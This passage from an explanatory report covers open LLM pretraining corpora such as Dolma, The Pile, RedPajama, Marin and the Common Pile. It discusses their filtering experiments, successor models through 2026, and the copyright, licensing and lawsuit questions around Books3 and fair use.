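The team ran data ablations to choose between filters. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens, changing one decision at a time, and compared them on eight standard tests that they had checked for overlap with Dolma.

The C4 punctuation rule alone gave better models than either the full set of C4 rules or the full set of Gopher rules, and combining it with the Gopher rules worked best. This result goes against EleutherAI's untested view that such rules were too aggressive. It also helps explain why the C4 rules nearly doubled perplexity on Paloma in RedPajama-V2. Another C4 rule may have caused the increase, such as the one that drops every page containing a curly bracket.

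The toxicity experiment had the most awkward result. Ai2 trained two fastText classifiers on a public set of labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexually explicit text, and scored every sentence. It then compared two cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Content removed | Resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Generally worse |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | Generally better |

Ai2 chose the 0.4 setting anyway, because the stricter one would have left it short of its token target. Tokens were scarce partly because the team, to save storage and computation, had taken only enough of Common Crawl to reach 2 to 3 trillion tokens after an assumed tenfold reduction. Its filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates removed mostly different text, so together they removed more than the team had expected. The team promised to start with more of the crawl next time and to filter it more strictly.

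This doesn't settle EleutherAI's argument that models should learn from offensive text, because the tests measured general ability, not toxic behaviour. A cut-off of 0.0004 also removes almost any sentence that the classifiers score above zero, including many that few readers would call toxic. The models may have improved simply because the filter removed a third of the text, much of it poor.

Other experiments settled smaller questions:

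- **Reddit threads.** Models did better when each post and comment was a separate document than when Ai2 joined a thread into a dialogue. Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting of the joined threads did the damage.
- **Code.** Adding rules from StarCoder, another open code project, to RedPajama's improved predictions of code and scores on the general tests. The extra rules drop, among other things, files with too few or too many comments.
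- **Personal data.** Masking details and deleting them gave equally good models, as one would expect when so few documents are affected.

Soldaini and colleagues warn that choices made with models of about a billion parameters may not suit larger ones. They also tested only one type of architecture.

### Dolma against The Pile and RedPajama

The team also used the 1.2-billion-parameter setup to compare whole corpora. They trained a separate model on 150 billion tokens from each of Dolma, The Pile, RedPajama-V1, C4, RefinedWeb and the English part of mC4, a multilingual version of C4. They measured each model's perplexity on Paloma, which gives every domain equal weight however much text it has.

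The model trained on The Pile did well, the one trained on Dolma nearly matched it, and the one trained on RedPajama-V1 came fairly close. The models trained on the three web-only corpora did clearly worse. Dolma's result is the most useful, because web text makes up about four fifths of Dolma but under a third of The Pile. A fairly small amount of code, papers and social media seems to be enough to keep a mostly web corpus broad.

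Models trained on RefinedWeb did poorly on Paloma but scored highest in the RedPajama team's tests of question answering and reasoning. The same corpus can prepare a model well for standard tests but poorly for unusual kinds of text, so the ranking depends on which matters more to the developer. Paloma also favors The Pile, because both draw mostly on small, hand-picked sources. Several of Dolma's developers helped create Paloma.

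As a final check, Ai2 trained OLMo-1B on Dolma. It averaged 60.3 on the eight tests, against 59.4 for TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on about as many tokens. OLMo-1B scored higher than TinyLlama on four tests, lower on three and the same on one. Pythia-1B, trained on The Pile, averaged 54.5 but was trained on about a tenth as many tokens. StableLM 2 averaged 66.5, but its developers had not published the composition of their data. OLMo-1B was an ordinary small model by the standards of early 2024, and that was about the result Ai2 needed to show that Dolma worked.

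### Documentation

EleutherAI had documented the contents of The Pile. Ai2 documented Dolma's contents in a datasheet, and also published the experiments behind its decisions and the software that implemented them. A reader who doubts the toxicity cut-off can look up the results for both thresholds, change the threshold and run the filter again.

The Dolma toolkit has two main operations. The first, filtering, scores each document, paragraph or sentence and removes or replaces any that fail a test. The second combines files, repeats chosen sources and finds duplicates. The toolkit can also load test questions into its Bloom filter and flag any training text that matches them. In a trial that imitated C4's recipe, filtering took 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, filtering all 200 TB of Dolma's raw text would take about five days on one rented machine with 192 virtual processors.

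Ai2 also set up a form for requesting data removal. Soldaini and colleagues admit that nobody can inspect a corpus of this size by hand, so they can't fully describe its contents or the harm it might do.

### From Dolma 1.7 to Dolma 3

Ai2 kept revising Dolma, and Soldaini and colleagues report that version 1.7 significantly improved test scores with the model held constant. Ai2 trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models of the next generation, OLMo 2, on 5 trillion tokens and the 32-billion one on 6 trillion, according to its *Language models* page. Ai2 describes the largest as the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests.

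Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with a new corpus, Dolma 3. According to *Olmo 3*, the corpus has a part for each stage of training. The model trains first on Dolma 3 Mix, a broad collection of text, then on Dolmino, a selection of targeted, high-quality data, and finally on Longmino, which prepares it for long inputs. Ai2 drew on about four times as many snapshots as for Dolma 1.6, keeping its promise to start with more of the crawl.

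Ai2 has also become more systematic about how much of each kind of text to use. There are far too many possible combinations to test, so its researchers train a swarm of small models on random mixtures. If p is a list of proportions that add up to 1, each small model supplies one pair: a mixture p and a test score y. The researchers fit a function f to these pairs, so that f(p) predicts the score of a mixture nobody has tried, and then search for

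p* = arg max f(p)

the mixture with the highest predicted score. The method relies on an assumption that the best mixture for a small model is also good for a large one.

In the launch announcement for *Olmo 3*, Ai2 called its base models the strongest with publicly available data, code and weights. It also said the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had narrowed the gap with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

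Ai2 was still pretraining models from scratch at the end of 2026. In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) described new training software as "one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo". The software can train models that have up to trillions of parameters but use only some of them for each token. On 30 November, Ai2 wrote that its "commitment to making high impact AI research broadly accessible remains unchanged".

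On the same day, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as successors to Pythia, the models EleutherAI trained on The Pile and that researchers have used since 2023 to study how models learn. Pythia's largest model scores no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so it is little use for studying more advanced abilities. The Olmicro release includes the training data and 1,707 copies of the models saved during training, which let researchers see when an ability appears.

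The amount of data limited how large Olmicro could be. According to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of the technical report, Ai2 pretrained each model on 2,000 tokens per parameter, not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary. That is about 100 times the ratio usually considered the most efficient use of computing power. At that ratio, the roughly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data are enough for a model of about 3 billion parameters. The largest Olmicro used 5.07 trillion of those tokens, more than all of Dolma 1.6.

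### Tracing an ability to its training data

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, researchers at Georgia Tech, used Dolma 3 to study where a model's social reasoning comes from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes their method. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document shaped a model's answer to a particular question. The estimates are meaningful only if the model trained on the document, so the researchers needed a model with published training data.

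Dolma 3 has about 1.26 billion documents by Ai2's count, sorted into 576 categories by topic and format. Matlin and Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million, or about 10,000 per category, and estimated their influence on Olmo 3's answers to four tests. SocialIQA tested reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tested reasoning about school science. The other two tested factual knowledge of social science and of science and technology.

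Knowledge of social science depended on much the same explanatory writing as knowledge of science and technology, while SocialIQA relied on literature, writing about social life, customer-support conversations and question-and-answer threads. Text rich in dialogue also mattered more for both reasoning tests than for the two knowledge tests.

Influence scores are only estimates, so the researchers also made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is good evidence that the method finds documents that matter, since the comparison rules out a general effect of unlearning literature. It doesn't show how a model trained without those documents would perform, because unlearning only approximates such training. Ai2 cautions against concluding that more literature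 would improve social reasoning.

Open data also lets researchers repeat a training run. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining Olmo 3 7B from scratch on Google's chips and software. The new model matched the original on text and tests held out from training. Using the same data let Google's engineers test the hardware and software alone. The RedPajama team could not do this when it tried to match LLaMA, because it had to recreate the training data.

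### Open data in 2026

Ai2's corpora are now part of much larger pools. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, another project that trains open models, assembled 152 open datasets totaling 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. This pool is about eight times the size of Dolma 1.6 and within the 15 to 40 trillion tokens that Held gives for recent models with public weights.

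Marin's software first removes duplicates across all the datasets at once, a total of 2.13 trillion tokens, or 8%. It then deletes every document that shares a run of 13 words with a test, which removes another 13.66 billion tokens. Held notes that dataset labels don't reliably identify such documents, because a file marked as training data may contain the questions of a well-known test. The software sorts the remaining documents into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five levels of quality. To decide how often to sample from each group, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a function to their scores, much as Ai2 does.

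Marin's software downloads the datasets from their original publishers, and Marin doesn't republish them. If a publisher withdraws a document, later runs of the pipeline won't include it. Held accepts that this makes the corpus impossible to reproduce exactly.

The datasets are less varied than their number suggests. Most of Marin's tokens come from a few large collections by Ai2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European project, which in turn derive from a few public archives, including Common Crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) points out that open corpora from C4 onwards have competed on filtering, but that no filter can recover a page Common Crawl never fetched.

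## Licences, consent and copyright, 2020–2026

Common Crawl, EleutherAI, Together and Ai2 have all let people download their data, but they don't own most of the text in it. Anyone who trains on one of these corpora has to consider four separate layers of rights:

| Layer | Who can give permission | What the permission covers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's terms of use | Common Crawl | Use of the archive |
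| Dataset licence | The makers of the corpus | Their selection and arrangement of the texts |
| Code licence | The programmers | The software that filters or loads the data |
| Rights in each page | The author or publisher | The text itself |

Suppose a newspaper publishes a copyrighted article. Common Crawl copies the page into a snapshot, and its terms of use require users to respect the page owner's rights. Ai2 extracts the text and includes it in Dolma, which it publishes under ODC-BY, an open database licence that users can satisfy by crediting Ai2.

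Dolma's ODC-BY licence expressly excludes copyright in the individual texts. If a newspaper has not consented to the use of an article in the dataset, a user may copy it to train a model only if an exception to copyright applies, such as fair use in the United States. Ai2 also needs an exception to copy the article and publish it in the dataset.

### The Pile's three tests

Gao and colleagues graded each of The Pile's 22 sources on three tests:

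- **Public:** the data is freely and readily available online. Paywalled text fails, even if the paywall is easy to get around, and so does text available only by torrent.
- **Terms of service:** the team obtained and used the data in a way known to fit the terms of whoever hosts it.
- **Author's consent:** the authors agreed to the use, or had reason to expect uses such as research. Unclear consent counts as no consent.

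The Pile paper classifies Pile-CC as public and compliant with its host's terms of service, but without authors' consent. The host is presumably Common Crawl, so the terms-of-service rating doesn't cover the terms of the websites that Common Crawl copied.

The first test was lenient enough to count Books3 as public because Shawn Presser, who co-wrote The Pile paper, had reposted the collection. The books came from Bibliotik, a private site where members shared pirated books by torrent. The paper says this use complied with the host's terms, but calls that "somewhat misleading" because the books' owners had never authorised the host to post them.

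Five sources failed both of the other tests. Gao and colleagues argued that including them added little harm because the data was already widely used. By that reasoning, any new copy of a pirated text would be excusable once enough people had it.

### The fair-use argument in 2026

The EleutherAI team noticed that publishing a corpus might break copyright law even if training on it did not. They gave three reasons for thinking The Pile was lawful in the United States:

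- Non-commercial, not-for-profit use is "preemptively fair use", they wrote, citing the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on home video recorders.
- The use is transformative, because the original documents are no good for training in their original form and The Pile's version is no good for the documents' original purposes.
- Copying whole texts is necessary, because models learn from connections between distant parts of a text.

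To decide whether a use is fair, US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. The Pile's argument doesn't address the effect on the market. Its first reason also overstated the protection for non-commercial use. The Supreme Court in 1984 only presumed that such use was fair, and evidence of market harm could overcome that presumption. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that had lent out scanned books for free.

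Courts have accepted the second reason more readily, at least for training. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained on pirated books, according to White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*. Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's training "exceedingly transformative", and Judge Vince Chhabria called Meta's "highly transformative".

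Both rulings had limits. Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent central library, according to BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. The law professor Contreras (2026) writes in a summary that Chhabria considers training "usually not fair use", and attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering".

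On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the start-up Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court regarded the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case".

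Commentators disagree about the effect on language models. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues that the court's reasoning should concern those sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the law wrong and did fair use a disservice.

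The decision probably threatens general web corpora less than Madigan's title suggests. Ross used Westlaw's text to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, whereas most pages in Common Crawl face no such competitor. The ruling also doesn't bind the California courts hearing most of the cases about The Pile and RedPajama. US courts had still not settled the question on 5 November, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Another decision may come from New York, where both sides in the authors' case against OpenAI have finished their written arguments (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

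All these rulings concern companies that trained AI systems. Publishing a corpus is harder to defend, because anyone who downloads Books3 can read a whole novel. EleutherAI's claim that its version doesn't serve the original purpose is therefore weak for books and for any news article that filtering leaves intact. Alsup also distinguished training on books from keeping a pirated library, which supports the same conclusion.

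### Books3, from release to removal

Presser released Books3 in October 2020, and EleutherAI put it in The Pile because books help models handle long passages and tell coherent stories. Authors suing Apple say Books3 contains 196,640 books.

Together announced RedPajama on 17 April 2023. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a suit against the company, the original dataset page said that RedPajama included Books3. Together's announcement described the same portion as "a corpus of open books".

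That summer the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance demanded that The Eye, which hosted The Pile, take down Books3. The Eye did so in August. In October the standalone copy disappeared from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A notice there said it "is defunct and no longer accessible due to reported copyright infringement". RedPajama's page now gives the same reason for removing its copy.

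Ai2 left Books3 out of Dolma because, as Soldaini and colleagues explain, it was at the centre of continuing legal cases.

### The lawsuits

Authors have sued at least seven companies over The Pile, Books3 or RedPajama. These suits are all proposed class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many.

| Defendant | Data at issue | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML | RedPajama | Summary judgment hearing set for 18 December 2026 |
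| Nvidia | The Pile | Main claims survived in May 2026; final summary judgment briefs due on 23 November |
| Apple | RedPajama, including Books3 | Apple answered the combined complaint in March 2026 |
| Together | RedPajama, including Books3 | Amended complaint in April 2026; still listed in August |
| Cerebras | The Pile | Still listed in August 2026 |
| Salesforce | RedPajama and The Pile | Still listed in April 2026 |
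| Snowflake | RedPajama and Books3 | Filed by January 2026 |

Summary judgment lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the important facts are undisputed, so the Databricks hearing could produce the first fair-use decision in this group. Judge Charles Breyer moved the hearing from 30 October, according to *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these cases. The Nvidia date comes from the same blog's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) and may have changed since February.

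Databricks argued that the authors had accused it only of copying their books while developing its DBRX models, not of including them in the final training data. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026), Judge Breyer let the claim go ahead. He left open how closely the copying was connected to the finished models, and wrote that Databricks "may ultimately prevail". If the claim succeeds, developers could be liable for testing a corpus that they later reject, and data ablations depend on such tests.

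Judge Jon Tigar let a group of authors proceed with claims that Nvidia copied their books and contributed to copying by others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). He dismissed their vicarious infringement claim, but they may try again. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that the authors also accuse Nvidia of giving customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile. An open licence on such scripts would not protect a company from this kind of claim.

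The case against Apple combines three suits, the first filed on 5 September 2025. In its answer, Apple (2026) admits that it trained OpenELM, a non-commercial research model, on RedPajama's "Books" portion, and that RedPajama included Books3. It says it does not know whether the plaintiffs' books were included. It pleads fair use and relies on the two California rulings, but it filed the answer six months before the Third Circuit's decision.

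Darius James and three other authors are suing Together, alleging that it copied Books3, republished it and encouraged others to use it. This suit is the most direct test of whether publishing a corpus is legal. James also sued Snowflake and Cerebras, according to *Book author Darius James goes on offensive v. shadow libraries* (2026) on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The blog's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the suits against Together and Cerebras on 29 August, and its April map included Salesforce.

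Much of the evidence against Together comes from its own publications. James and the other authors cite its dataset page, its boast about download numbers and the copyright notice on its code. James's suit against Cerebras quotes a research article in which the company said it had trained models on The Pile. The suits therefore give developers a reason to say less about their data, which would make the data harder for outsiders to check.

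### What the RedPajama and Dolma licences allow

Together publishes the RedPajama code under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but does not license the texts itself. The version 1 dataset page refers users to each source's terms, and the version 2 page refers them to Common Crawl's terms of use. This is less convenient than a single licence, but it makes clear that Together can't grant permission to use the texts.

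Ai2 first released Dolma in August 2023 under its ImpACT licence, which sets conditions according to a product's estimated risk. Users had to give their contact details and say what they planned to do with the data. They also had to report anything they made from it, pass on the same restrictions, and avoid uses such as military surveillance and disinformation. These conditions conflict with the usual meaning of open data, which anyone may use for any purpose.

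In April 2024 Ai2 switched Dolma's licence to ODC-BY. This removed Ai2's restrictions on use but didn't change anyone's rights in the underlying web pages. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, considers most of Dolma's content still proprietary.

Soldaini and colleagues defend Ai2's release of Dolma on the grounds that researchers need the training data itself to study what a model has memorised, whether it saw test questions during training, and which documents influenced an answer. They also argue that the data helps developers judge whether a model suits their purpose. These are good reasons for the law to allow publication, and they may help a fair-use defence, but they don't replace permission from the people who wrote the text.

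### The Common Pile

In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a corpus meant to avoid the problem. *The Common Pile v0.1*, by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, describes 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either in the public domain or under licences that allow anyone to use, change and share the work, including commercially.

The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with markers of Creative Commons licences, which authors use to permit reuse in advance. Because a marker may apply only to a photograph on the page, the team checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept the 537 where the licence covered all the writing. This left about 51 million pages. Quality filtering and deduplication reduced them to about 7 million, while Dolma 1.6 has roughly 500 times as many.

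The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter Comma models, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text, including LLaMA-7B, on more than half of the tests. It was good at academic knowledge and code but weaker on everyday common sense. That fits Matlin and Chakraborty's later findings, since much of the writing that social reasoning draws on is under copyright.

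The comparison shows that a developer could match the open models of 2023 using openly licensed text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of licensing, because the models also differed in their mix of sources. Matching newer models would be much harder. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, was well ahead of Comma, and there is far less openly licensed text than that.

False labels are another risk. Someone can copy an article they don't own and post it under a Creative Commons licence, a practice known as licence laundering. The label has no legal force, but a program that searches for licence markers can't detect this. Checking large domains by hand catches some of these cases, but not a copied article on a site that is otherwise labelled correctly.

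### Opting out

Site owners can refuse the crawler in robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid. Common Crawl says that its crawler obeys this file, which affects only future visits. Common Crawl also keeps an opt-out registry, but this helps with older snapshots only if the people who already hold them check the registry and act on it.

Deleting pages from the archive has proved difficult. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's files still contained articles that publishers had asked it to remove. Common Crawl rejected the article's portrayal of its work.

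Opt-outs can also come too late for pages collected by companies' own crawlers. Apple has run a crawler since about 2015, but publishers could not refuse the use of their pages for training until about June 2024. Apple announced Apple Intelligence that month, having already trained its models partly on crawled pages.

Once people have downloaded a corpus, its publisher can't recall their copies. In April 2024, six months after Books3 disappeared from Hugging Face, Apple released OpenELM, which was trained on RedPajama's "Books" portion. Marin's pipeline drops withdrawn texts from later training runs, but it can't remove them from a model already trained on them.
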